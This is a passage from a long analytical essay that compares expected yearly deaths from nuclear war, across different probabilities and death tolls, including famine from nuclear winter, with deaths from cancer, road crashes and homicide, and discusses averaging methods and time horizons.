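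Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war* reports that, at the launch, the committee urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. Its main recommendation was that different teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. Most nuclear winter studies now share the same underlying simulations, so their agreement is weak evidence that their results are right. Toon said in October 2026 that no federal agency had started a research programme.

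The United Nations has also set up an independent scientific panel of 21 experts, which will report to the General Assembly in 2027 on the effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its chair described its progress to member states in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (Cetto, 2025). The members include Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*, so both sides of the soot dispute may be represented. The panel's budget is very tight, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit.

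Until that report appears, the UN's last full assessment is the *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988). Its 11 experts concluded that a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people directly and that the indirect effects could kill billions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Nearly forty years later, Toon's proportions of direct and indirect deaths are much the same.

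### Ultraviolet radiation and other later deaths

Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes simulations by Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues in which a fairly small India–Pakistan war harms the ozone layer as much as a larger US–Russian one.

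The resulting skin cancer would kill far fewer people than hunger. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used two existing simulations of a war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot to estimate the extra ultraviolet exposure in each country. They assumed that every 1% rise in exposure raises skin cancer rates by a fixed percentage, and followed each age group for the rest of its life. The two simulations gave 5,300 and 9,800 extra deaths in the first 10 to 15 years, and about 21,000 and 75,000 over a century.

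Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000, the study's baseline year. Even the higher estimate therefore adds only about as many deaths over a hundred years as skin cancer normally causes in one. This total equals 0.03% of the 255 million people without food after the same war. The paper's key points refer to "massive amounts" of extra skin cancer deaths, which does not fit these numbers.

Xu and colleagues estimate that fewer people would die of skin cancer after a US–Russian war than without one. Within six months, soot would block about 90% of ultraviolet-B light, the kind that causes most sunburn. By the eighth or ninth year, much of the soot would have fallen out but the ozone would still be thin, so ultraviolet-B would be about 40% above normal. The earlier drop would outweigh this rise, giving 8,500 fewer deaths after 15 years and at most about 17,000 fewer over the century. Xu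 and colleagues assumed that nobody would die of war or famine first and that people would spend as much time outdoors as before, so the fall is an artefact of considering skin cancer alone. They did not estimate the harm to crops and animals, which could matter more than skin cancer, although other research suggests that only the most severe wars would cause serious crop damage from ultraviolet light.

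Researchers have barely begun to count deaths from failing public services. At a workshop held by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, speakers warned that sea ice could close ports that have no icebreakers, and that shortages of medicines and equipment would last for years (*Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War*, 2026). One recent study found that deeper ground frost would probably disrupt drinking water across much of the northern hemisphere. In NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), Nick Ritchie, a professor at the University of York, argues that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from the explosions. None of this work estimates the number of deaths, so the totals in the table leave them out.

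### Averaging over wars of different sizes

Estimating a single death toll, given that a nuclear war happens, requires averaging over wars that differ a thousandfold in size. In the earlier example, the global war accounted for most of the expected deaths despite being less likely than the regional one, so using only the most typical war gives a poor estimate.

The table gives an example with three kinds of war. The share of nuclear wars of each kind is invented, with 70% assumed to be about as deadly as an accidental launch by one submarine. The two columns of deaths use the estimates already described, the first without famine and the second with famine on the scale that Xia and colleagues calculated.

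| Kind of war | Share of wars | Deaths without famine | Deaths if famine follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch from one submarine | 70% | 7 million | 7 million |
| India–Pakistan war, 250 weapons of 50 kilotons | 20% | 100 million | 1.4 billion |
| US–Russian war, 4,400 weapons | 10% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |
| Weighted average | | 61 million | 815 million |

Without famine, the average is 0.7 × 7 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 360, or 61 million deaths. Only one war in ten is between the US and Russia, but those wars account for 59% of the average without famine and 65% with it. Accidental launches make up most of the wars but only 8% of the average without famine and less than 1% with it. If each of them killed 100,000 people instead of 7 million, the average without famine would fall only to 56 million.

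The choice between the two columns matters more than any other. Famine on this scale would happen only if the fires lofted enough soot and trade and new foods failed to make up for the lost food. Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance puts the chance of famine at 25%, so expected deaths are 0.75 × 61 million + 0.25 × 815 million, or about 250 million. Each additional ten percentage points in the chance of famine adds about 75 million deaths. This method is crude because a famine could be partial, and a large war is more likely than a small one to cause a severe famine.

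The average also depends on the weight given to the largest war. Moving half of its 10% to the accidental launches lowers the average from 250 million to about 170 million. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament provide a rough check on the illustration. With a 25% chance of famine, 7.5% of the wars in the illustration kill more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' yearly figures for that outcome and for a weapon killing more than 1,000 people imply a share of about 10%, and the nuclear experts' figures imply about 18%. By that standard, the illustration is slightly optimistic.

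The average death toll also has to cover the same wars as the probability it is multiplied by. The 250 million average covers every nuclear war in the table, so it goes with the probability of any nuclear use. Forecasts of wars that kill more than 10 million people leave out the accidental launches. Of the remaining wars, two thirds are between India and Pakistan and one third are between the United States and Russia, and the average rises to about 800 million. Multiplying the probability of any nuclear use by 800 million would overstate expected deaths about threefold.

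## Multiplying probability by deaths: worked comparisons

The break-even death toll depends only on yearly deaths from the common cause and the annual probability of nuclear war, so calculating it requires no estimate of how deadly a war would be. The table shows it for annual probabilities of 1% (Hellman), 0.25% (the nuclear experts' median), 0.1% (the rough middle), 0.05% (the superforecasters) and, for comparison, 0.01%.

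| Annual probability | Cancer (9.8 million a year) | Road crashes (1.16 million) | Homicide (415,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980 million | 116 million | 42 million |
| 0.25% | 3.9 billion | 464 million | 166 million |
| 0.1% | 9.8 billion | 1.2 billion | 415 million |
| 0.05% | 20 billion | 2.3 billion | 830 million |
| 0.01% | 98 billion | 12 billion | 4.2 billion |

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so three of the cancer tolls and one of the road tolls are impossible. Cancer's 9.8 million yearly deaths are 0.12% of that population. If the annual probability of nuclear war is below 0.12%, its expected yearly deaths are lower than cancer's, even if the war would kill everyone. The corresponding thresholds are 0.014% for road crashes and 0.005% for homicide. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.05% can therefore rank cancer above nuclear war without taking any position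 on nuclear winter.

At the experts' yearly probability of 0.25%, the average war would have to kill 3.9 billion people, nearly half of humanity, for expected deaths to match those from cancer. An average that high is very hard to reach because it covers every war included in the 0.25%. In the illustrative mix of wars used earlier, wars that kill more than 10 million people cause an average of 2.7 billion deaths, even if a severe famine always follows.

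At Hellman's 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, the ranking depends on the chance of famine. A US–Russian war that kills 360 million people without famine and 5.3 billion with it would kill 980 million on average if the chance of famine were about 13%. Multiplying by 1% gives 9.8 million expected deaths a year, so a reader who thinks both probabilities are reasonable should rank nuclear war level with cancer.

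### Expected deaths for different probabilities and tolls

In the next table, the brackets in each cell list the common causes of death that kill fewer people per year than the expected number of deaths in that cell.

| Annual probability | 10 million deaths | 100 million | 300 million | 1 billion | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 million (homicide) | 3 million (homicide, road) | 10 million (all three) | 50 million (all three) |
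| 0.25% | 25,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 (homicide) | 2.5 million (homicide, road) | 12.5 million (all three) |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million (homicide) | 5 million (homicide, road) |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 (homicide) | 2.5 million (homicide, road) |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 (homicide) |

Expected deaths from nuclear war exceed yearly cancer deaths in only three of the 25 cells, and in one of those the two are nearly equal. A 1% chance of a war that kills a billion people gives 10 million expected deaths, which is more than GLOBOCAN's count of cancer deaths but less than the Global Burden of Disease estimate of 10.4 million. For a war that kills 10 million people, expected deaths do not exceed the deaths from any of the three causes at any of these probabilities.

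The earlier estimates suggest which cells are most plausible. For wars that kill more than 10 million people, the forecasts suggest a probability of 0.05% to 0.3% a year, and the illustrative average toll is about 800 million, assuming a 25% chance of famine. Multiplying these gives 400,000 to 2.4 million expected deaths a year. For any use of a nuclear weapon in war, a probability of 0.3% to 1% a year and an average toll of 250 million give 750,000 to 2.5 million. Both calculations use the same illustrative wars, so their agreement is not independent evidence, but it does suggest that the definitions have not been mixed up.

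On these figures, expected deaths from nuclear war are between the toll of homicide and about twice the toll of road crashes. Cancer kills at least four times as many people. The result depends heavily on the assumption about famine. Without famine, the average toll of a war falls to about 190 million, and expected deaths fall to roughly 90,000 to 560,000 a year. If famine always followed, expected deaths would be 1.4 to 8 million a year, still fewer than from cancer.

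### The United States alone

The ranking can change for a single country, because deaths from a nuclear war would be less evenly spread around the world than deaths from cancer. Americans account for about 3.5% of the world's road deaths and 5.5% of its homicides, but they might be half of the people killed directly in a war between the United States and Russia.

The probability has to change as well, since a war between India and Pakistan would kill few Americans directly. The next table therefore uses the probability of a war that hits the United States. Rethink Priorities put the chance of any nuclear war at 1.1% a year and the chance of a US–Russian one at 0.38%. The yearly American death counts for comparison are 613,000 for cancer, 41,000 for road crashes and 23,000 for homicide.

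| Annual probability | 30 million American deaths | 100 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 (homicide, road) | 1 million (all three) | 3 million (all three) |
| 0.38% | 114,000 (homicide, road) | 380,000 (homicide, road) | 1.1 million (all three) |
| 0.1% | 30,000 (homicide) | 100,000 (homicide, road) | 300,000 (homicide, road) |
| 0.05% | 15,000 | 50,000 (homicide, road) | 150,000 (homicide, road) |

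The two higher tolls correspond to 28% and 88% of Americans, the range that Max Tegmark took from a 1979 US government report. *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* (Tan, 2023) averages three estimates of direct deaths in a war between NATO and Russia (34, 51 and 100 million) to get 62 million, about twice the lowest toll. Arsenals have shrunk so much since 1979 that the 300 million toll is hard to defend unless it includes deaths from famine.

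If a nuclear war that would kill 100 million Americans and 100 million other people has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, it accounts for 200,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, about half the toll of homicide. Within the United States, it accounts for 100,000 expected deaths a year, more than road crashes and homicide combined. Under the same assumptions, nuclear war ranks below homicide worldwide but above it in the United States.

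Even if a nuclear war killed every American, its annual probability would have to be at least 0.18% for the expected deaths to match US deaths from cancer. The worldwide threshold is lower, at 0.12%, because cancer kills a smaller share of the world's population than of Americans. In a country that nobody would target, nearly all the expected deaths would come from hunger, so the ranking there depends almost entirely on how much soot the war produced and how much it disrupted trade.

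### Why two published answers differ by a factor of 450

In *The Top 10 Reasons to Reduce the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (HuffPost, 2016), Tegmark compared military threats to the United States by expected deaths. For a nuclear explosion in New York, he multiplied a 10% yearly chance, which he called very pessimistic, by a death toll in the millions and got a few hundred thousand expected deaths a year. For accidental nuclear war with Russia, he used a 1% yearly chance. He estimated that such a war would kill 150 to 450 million people without a nuclear winter and more than 5 billion with a severe one, which gives 1.5 to 50 million expected deaths a year.

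The bottom of that range is higher than the toll from road crashes. The top is five times the toll from cancer and not far below the roughly 60 million deaths each year from all causes.

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for ALLFED, arrived at a far lower figure in a comment on 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons problem profile*. He adjusted the work of CEARCH, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which compares charitable causes. His figure is built up in four steps:

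1. CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (2024) puts the chance of a war with at least 100 nuclear detonations in the United States, Russia or China at 0.0991% a year.
2. In CEARCH's model, about 80% of such wars cause no significant cooling. Pinsent (2024), in *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, gives the result as 75,000 expected deaths a year from the cooling.
3. Grilo lowered the deaths from cooling to 0.00073% of the world's population a year, or about 60,000 people, partly because he expects mild cooling to kill fewer people than CEARCH does.
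4. He then added the people killed directly. He had estimated elsewhere that famine would kill 1.16 times as many people as the explosions, so he multiplied the famine deaths by 1 + 1/1.16, or 1.86.

This gives 0.00136% of humanity a year, or about 110,000 people. Dividing by the 0.0991% annual probability gives an implied toll of about 1.4% of humanity, or 110 million deaths, per war.

| Calculation | Annual probability | Deaths per war | Expected deaths per year |
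|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, severe nuclear winter | 1% | 5 billion | 50 million |
| Tan | 0.6% | 3.2 billion | 19 million |
| Tegmark, no nuclear winter | 1% | 150 million | 1.5 million |
| Grilo, adjusting CEARCH | 0.1% | 110 million | 110,000 |

Tegmark's highest figure is about 450 times Grilo's, with a factor of ten coming from the probability and a factor of 45 from the death toll. His lowest figure is only about 13 times Grilo's, and nearly all of that difference comes from the probability, because the tolls of 150 million and 110 million are similar. Someone who doubts nuclear winter therefore disagrees with Grilo mainly about how likely war is.

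Tegmark supports his 1% with near misses and Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis. He treats it as a cautious figure for accidental war alone, and thinks a deliberate, unprovoked attack is much less likely. Near misses are weak support for any particular number, since a long list of them barely changes the estimate. The 1% is more than twice the highest forecast of a war that kills at least 10 million people. But it is close to the median of Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, so it isn't outlandish.

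CEARCH's 0.1% is closer to the forecasts. ALLFED objected that CEARCH had passed over peer-reviewed work with probabilities of up to 1% a year. Grilo replied that those estimates cover the launch of a nuclear weapon by the United States or Russia, which need not lead to 100 detonations in the three countries. His reply is fair, but the 0.1% excludes a war between India and Pakistan, which most of the experts CEARCH consulted considered one of the main threats of a war with 100 or more detonations. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of 100 detonations anywhere at 0.3%. If the other 0.2% were all wars between India and Pakistan that killed 27 to 97 million people directly, they would add 54,000 to 194,000 expected deaths a year, which could nearly triple Grilo's total even without counting deaths from famine.

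The death toll depends mostly on the amount of soot. For the India–Pakistan war scenario on which the Rutgers and Los Alamos groups disagree, Pinsent used the Rutgers figure of 5 million tonnes as his high estimate. For his low estimate, he reduced a Los Alamos figure from 0.2 million tonnes to 0.0044 million. He then spread his probability between the two estimates. He also assumed that only about 30% of detonations would hit cities, and that continued trade would usually prevent mass famine after mild cooling.

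ALLFED disputed the cut to the Los Alamos figure. Grilo defended it by pointing out that the Los Alamos model turned all the burned carbon into soot, whereas ALLFED's co-founder had put the share at about 2%, which would justify dividing the figure by 47. In the original model, a quarter of large wars cool the land by more than 0.66°C. Replacing the low estimate with 0.5 million tonnes of soot raises that threshold to 3°C. Counting only wars with at least 1,000 detonations raises it to just 1.24°C, so the amount of soot per burning city matters more than the number of warheads.

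CEARCH's own estimates changed just as much. In 2023 Tan multiplied a probability of 0.6% a year by 3.12 billion famine deaths, which gives about 19 million deaths a year. The following year Pinsent estimated 75,000 deaths a year from cooling, which is 250 times lower. The probability fell by a factor of six and the famine toll per war by a factor of about 41. Tan had spent one week on the question, without consulting experts, and expressed low confidence in the findings.

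Grilo's earlier work also gives a much higher number than his later comment. *Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war* (2023) puts the chance of a war with more than about 1,000 detonations at 3.3% by 2050 and the famine toll at 392 million, or about 500,000 expected famine deaths a year. Adding direct deaths in the same ratio gives some 920,000, more than twice the toll of homicide and close to that of road crashes. The annual probability is about the same as CEARCH's, so nearly all of the eightfold difference comes from the toll per war. The later comment's 110,000 is defensible as a low estimate.

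### Averaging when estimates disagree

If estimates of the probability of nuclear war next year are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and each has a one in three chance of being right, the number to multiply by deaths is their average, (1% + 0.1% + 0.01%)/3, or 0.37%. With a toll of 800 million, this gives about 3 million expected deaths, about two and a half times the number killed in road crashes each year. Many people would use the middle estimate instead, which gives 800,000 expected deaths, fewer than road crashes cause.

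The mean is higher than the typical estimate because high estimates pull it up much further than low ones pull it down. In this example, the 1% estimate accounts for 90% of the expected deaths, so the mean depends mostly on how much weight the highest credible estimate gets. Someone who gives 5% weight to the 1% estimate, 65% to 0.1% and 30% to 0.01% gets an average of 0.12%, close to the middle estimate.

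Some analysts prefer the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds and takes the root (the cube root for three). For 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the result is about 0.1%. In a comment on CEARCH's *Intermediate report on abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios*, Grilo argued that the ordinary average distorts a set of probabilities. Combining CEARCH's three probabilities with the geometric mean of odds cut the result to 17.9% of the original.

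The geometric mean limits the effect of careless high guesses, but a careless low guess can distort it. One of the five estimates in Tan's report starts from the number of wars between states since 1946 and treats every pair of countries as equally likely to fight. It then assumes a 10% chance at each of three steps of escalation, and ends at 0.00003% a year. But India and Pakistan are far more likely to fight than a random pair of countries, and have done so twice since both acquired nuclear weapons. The other four estimates run from 0.39% to 2.21%. Leaving out the lowest estimate raises the geometric mean from about 0.11% to about 0.83%, but raises the ordinary average only from 0.88% to 1.1%.

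The geometric mean makes most sense when several forecasters have each made some error in reading the same evidence. When the estimates are rival theories, only one of which can be right, expected deaths require the ordinary average. The dispute over soot looks like the second case. Grilo derived two figures for the soot that each kiloton of explosive power used on a city would send into the stratosphere, 31.5 tonnes from the Los Alamos work and 2,150 tonnes from the Rutgers group, and used their geometric mean, 260 tonnes. Giving each view a 50% chance yields an average of about 1,090 tonnes, 4.2 times as much. Since he treats famine deaths as roughly proportional to soot, his 920,000 expected deaths a year would become about 2.5 million, twice the toll of road crashes.

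Grilo avoided a higher average because he found that a reasonable-looking smooth curve fitted through the two soot figures could have an absurdly high upper end. If the two figures mark the middle half of the curve, its mean is 16 times the Rutgers figure, which is already the pessimistic one. Averaging over a wide range therefore requires a ceiling, such as the world's population for a death toll or the amount of material in cities for soot. Pinsent capped his curve at 5 million tonnes, but its mean of about 0.7 million tonnes is still well above its median of about 0.15 million.

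### Common errors and how to spot them

Most bad comparisons get the arithmetic right and go wrong in choosing the inputs. Six errors are common:

- **Pairing the chance of any detonation with the toll of all-out war.** 80,000 Hours gives a typical range of 0.25% to 2.5% a year for a nuclear conflict of any size, and suspects that figures above 1% are too high. Multiplied by 5 billion deaths, the range becomes 12.5 to 125 million a year. The upper figure is twice the number of people who now die of all causes, which should make anyone suspicious. With a matching average toll of 250 million, the range is 0.6 to 6 million.
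- **Using the worst case as the average.** Coverage of the famine research encourages this, as in Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict would wipe out 63%*, whose headline leaves out the assumptions about soot and trade. At 0.25% a year, 5.3 billion deaths give 13 million expected deaths and put nuclear war above cancer. An average of 800 million gives 2 million. The warning sign is a toll in the billions with no stated chance that the famine happens.
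- **Using the most typical war as the average.** In Grilo's 2023 model, the median nuclear war has 35 detonations and the mean has 342. The soot differs by the same factor of ten, 0.38 million tonnes against 3.7 million. Any calculation that describes one "most likely" war and stops there probably has this problem.
- **Treating a threshold as a toll.** The experts' 0.25% is for more than 10 million deaths, and multiplying it by exactly 10 million gives 25,000 expected deaths instead of about 2 million. The reverse mistake also happens. ALLFED complained that CEARCH had used the 2022 tournament's forecasts as the chance of a nuclear exchange, although they cover only wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity. This makes war look rarer than the forecasters thought. CEARCH gave those forecasts only about 2% of the weight, so the effect on its own estimate was small.
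- **Counting only some of the deaths.** Pinsent's 75,000 a year covers deaths from cooling and nothing else. Setting it beside all cancer deaths would leave out everyone killed by blast, burns and fallout, who make up nearly half of Grilo's total.
- **Using a crisis as a normal year.** During the war in Ukraine, Tegmark multiplied his guesses about how the fighting might escalate and got a one in six chance of nuclear war, according to Futurism. Combined with his worst-case toll, that would be more than 800 million expected deaths. As an estimate for one crisis it might be too high or about right. As a yearly average it is impossible to believe, because the chance of 81 quiet years at that rate is about one in 2.6 million.

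Some conclusions hold even if the inputs contain quite large errors. Scientific American's *Why 3,000 Scientists Think Nuclear Arsenals Make Us Less Safe* ranks a war between superpowers above nuclear terrorism for much the same reasons as Hellman, and this ranking requires only a rough ratio of probabilities. The ranking of nuclear war against road crashes is much more sensitive to the inputs, because halving the probability of war or doubling the chance of famine can reverse it.

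## Choosing the time horizon

If cancer deaths and the annual probability of nuclear war both stayed constant, the length of the period would not affect the comparison. A 0.1% annual probability of a war that kills 800 million people on average gives 800,000 expected deaths a year, against 9.8 million from cancer, or about 12 times as many. Over a century the totals are 80 million and 980 million, which is the same ratio.

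The time horizon does change the most likely outcome. Even at Hellman's estimate of a 1% chance of nuclear war a year, the most likely number of nuclear deaths in any single year is zero. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, adds that the most likely toll may be zero even over a few decades, and therefore prefers expected deaths as a guide. At 1% a year, a nuclear war becomes more likely than not after 69 years, when the chance of having avoided one (0.99^69) is just under one half.

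| Annual probability | 10 years | 25 years | 75 years | 100 years | Years until war is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 1,386 |
| 0.25% | 2.5% | 6.1% | 17% | 22% | 277 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% | 53% | 63% | 69 |

Even specialists can misjudge these totals. In *Atomic Horizons*, Persbo (2024) used an interim figure of 0.092% a year from the survey of nuclear experts and put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 20. The formula gives nearly 7%, or about 1 in 15.

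### When only one war can happen

Multiplying a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war by 100 years gives an average of one war per century, so the expected deaths equal the full toll of one war. That average includes a 26% chance of two or more wars. But a full-scale war might be impossible to repeat within a century, because it would use up the arsenals and destroy the states that built them. In that case, the expected deaths over the century are the 63% chance of a war multiplied by its toll.

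Assuming that at most one nuclear war can happen in the period lowers expected deaths only slightly, unless the probability is high and the period long. Over a century, it lowers them by 11% if the annual probability is 0.25%, and by 2% if it is 0.05%. Over ten years, the reduction is only 4% even at 1% a year. The correction may not apply to regional wars at all, since India and Pakistan could fight a nuclear war without preventing one elsewhere.

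Deaths from cancer, homicide and road traffic need a correction too, because people who die in a war cannot die of these causes later. Suppose that a nuclear war has a 1% chance of starting each year, that it would kill 5 billion people, and that the population would not recover that century. On average, 37% of the century would come after the war, with about 60% fewer people alive, so the century's cancer deaths would fall by roughly 22%. Correcting only the nuclear estimate would overstate cancer deaths relative to nuclear deaths.

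### When the probability itself is uncertain

Suppose the annual probability of nuclear war is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal likelihood. The chance of war next year is the average, 1%. Over a century, the chance is 9.5% in the first case and 85% in the second, which averages 47%. If the annual probability were known to be 1%, the chance over a century would be 63%.

The difference arises because the chance of at least one war in a century cannot exceed 100%. If the yearly chance is 1.9%, a war will probably come early, and the remaining years add little to that chance. Years without a war are also evidence that the yearly chance is low. After 50 of them, the lower value would look more plausible than the higher one, and the best estimate for the following year would have fallen from 1% to about 0.6%.

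The same effect applies to estimates based on the historical record. Laplace's rule gives 1.2% a year after 81 years without nuclear war. Treating that figure as a known constant gives a 70% chance of war in the next century. Applying the rule to the whole century gives 100/(81 + 100 + 1), or 55%. This is lower because the rule allows for the possibility that the true rate is much less than 1.2%.

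Someone unsure of the rate should therefore work out the probability over the century for each possible rate and average the results. Averaging the rates first overestimates the probability.

Converting a long-range forecast into a yearly figure causes the opposite error. In this example, a 47% chance over a century converts to 0.64% a year, but the chance in the first year is 1%. If the forecasters were unsure of the rate, the forecasts to 2045 and 2100 may somewhat understate the risk in the next year or two.

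### Projected growth of the common causes

Neither side of the comparison will stay constant. Sung and colleagues explain that IARC's projection of 17.5 million cancer deaths in 2050 reflects only changes in the size and age of the population.

The Global Burden of Disease researchers also forecast the risk factors behind cancer, such as smoking, and find nearly the same growth in deaths. In *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025), they expect 18.6 million deaths in 2050, with a range of 15.6 to 21.5 million. They forecast that the age-adjusted death rate will fall by 5.6% between 2024 and 2050. It would have to fall by about 41% to keep the number of deaths at today's level, based on Bray's calculation that this requires a 2% decline each year.

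If yearly cancer deaths rise in a straight line to 17.5 million in 2050, cancer will kill about 360 million people from 2025 to 2050, compared with 255 million if yearly deaths stay at the 2024 level.

The death toll of a nuclear war would also grow with the population, but by only about 18% by 2050. If the annual probability of nuclear war stayed at 0.1%, yearly cancer deaths would therefore rise from 12 times the expected yearly deaths from nuclear war to more than 18 times.

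Road deaths and homicides, by contrast, are falling. If they keep falling at their recent rates, about 980,000 people will die on the roads in 2050 and about 350,000 will be murdered. These figures simply extend recent trends, and the homicide trend in particular rests on weak data.

The overall burden of disease tends to change slowly. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (GBD 2021 Forecasting Collaborators, 2024) estimates that gradually eliminating many health risks by 2050, including smoking, high blood pressure, unsafe water and childhood malnutrition, would make the years of healthy life lost in 2050 15.4% lower than in the main forecast. The annual probability of nuclear war could change by a much larger percentage within a week.

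### How crises and agreements change the risk of war

The 2024 survey asked how particular events would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Williams and colleagues report that the median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it and an Iranian nuclear weapon would raise it by half, and gave each of these two events a 25% chance by 2030. The median expert also thought that six policies together, including a secure crisis communications network for leaders, would halve the risk.

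The time horizon determines whether a temporary crisis or a lasting agreement matters more. The next table varies the yearly risk, starting from the experts' estimate of 0.25%.

| Yearly risk | Chance over 5 years | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% throughout | 1.2% | 22% |
| Tripled for the first 5 years | 3.7% | 24% |
| Halved permanently | 0.6% | 12% |

A five-year crisis accounts for most of the short-term risk of nuclear war but has little effect on the risk over a century. Permanently halving the annual risk prevents only a small amount of risk over five years, but nearly half of the total risk over a hundred years.

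A constant average can still describe the risk of war well over a long period, even if the risk varies from year to year. For example, if the chance of war is 20% in one year of a century and about 0.81% in each of the other 99, the average is 1% a year. The chance of war over the century is then 64%, almost the same as with a steady 1%. This supports Hellman's use of a constant rate.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether the present is unusually dangerous. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one camp wanted to spread the risk evenly over time, while the other considered the period up to the end of 2024 especially volatile. The median forecasts still imply a nearly constant yearly risk. For a war that kills a tenth of humanity, the experts' figures imply about 0.11% a year up to 2030, 0.12% from then until 2050 and 0.10% for the rest of the century. The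 superforecasters' figures imply about 0.06%, 0.07% and 0.04% for the same periods. The small decline after 2050 could mean that forecasters expect a safer world, but uncertainty about a constant rate would also produce it.

### Does a small yearly risk make war nearly certain?

Scouras writes that even a very low annual likelihood, if it does not decrease, leads to near certainty of catastrophe over enough years. This is correct, but it can take thousands of years. Reaching a 99% chance of war takes about 460 years at 1% a year, 1,840 years at 0.25% and 9,200 years at 0.05%.

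People have often made the claim without the proviso or the time scale. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". A 99% chance over ten years would require a yearly chance of 37%, and the decade passed without a war. The article also repeats a common argument that a 1% chance of war in the next 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The correct figure is 87%, and reaching 99% would take more than 18,000 years.

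The Strategist's main objection is that years are not independent. The chance of war was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 had frightened both sides into more caution. This is true, but the argument does not require independence. The chance of avoiding war for T years is the product of each year's chance of avoiding it, given that no war has happened so far, whether or not the years influence each other. If the yearly risk always stays above some fixed positive level, however small, the product shrinks towards zero as T grows.

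Nuclear war can be avoided forever only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough that the risks, added up over all future years, come to a finite total. In an example from Richard Garwin, which the article quotes, the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the year before. The risks then add up to 1% × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5%, which is roughly the chance of a nuclear war for all time. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, it would never reach zero, as campaigners sometimes point out, but the total would never exceed 2%.

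Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the annual risk of nuclear war falls by a constant proportion every year, the probability that one eventually happens stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the risk doesn't fall, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, that probability is 1.

For the last case, suppose the yearly risk starts at 1%, the first cut is 20%, and each later cut is only 80% as large as the one before (16%, then 12.8%, and so on). The risk levels off at about 0.35% a year. The chance of war over the first century is about 31%, compared with 5% in Garwin's example, and war is certain in the long run. Early progress on arms control is therefore not enough to prevent war indefinitely if that progress slows to a stop.

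Nobody has shown that the risk is falling, let alone by a fifth every year. The long absence of war between great powers is weak evidence of a fall. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares the wars of 1823 to 2003 with simulated histories in which the rate of war never changes. About 62% of those simulations include a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, meaning at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. At the same constant rate, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War has a 43% chance of occurring in any given century. But large wars are so rare that the rate could have fallen considerably without a detectable change in the data, and the model doesn't test whether nuclear weapons changed leaders' behaviour.

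Rendall makes the best case for inevitability. He argues that nuclear war can be inevitable even though people cause it and can partly control it. Murder is also a human choice, yet we can be confident that a city with ten murders a year will have another in the next decade unless something drastic changes. He accepts that humanity might first solve the problem or be destroyed by something else, so his claim is that war will come if international politics stays much as it is.

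How much that claim matters depends on the annual rate. At 1% a year, the cumulative chance of nuclear war reaches 50% within 69 years, and it is reasonable to expect today's system of deterrence to last that long. At 0.05%, reaching 50% takes nearly 1,400 years, too long to assume that the system will stay unchanged. Hellman, who estimates the risk for the next year only, likewise wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that major events would change the risk appreciably over very long periods.

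### Which horizon suits which question

For this year's budget, the useful figures are the current death counts and the current probability of war, including any crisis under way. The one-war correction is negligible over a single year. Long-run averages and the Doomsday Clock are poor guides in a crisis. Scouras points out that the clock showed declining danger during the Cuban missile crisis and that the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 happened during the clock's safest period. If money spent this year has effects for decades, as a treaty or a campaign against smoking might, the horizon should cover the years in which those effects occur.

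A single lifetime is the natural horizon for someone asking about their own risk or their children's. Hellman notes that if the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience one in an expected lifetime of about 85 years. Because a person could survive the war, the next table multiplies the chance of war over 75 years by the share of the world's population that an average war would kill, assuming an average toll of 800 million out of 8.3 billion people. The figures for road crashes and homicide are today's death rates multiplied by 75.

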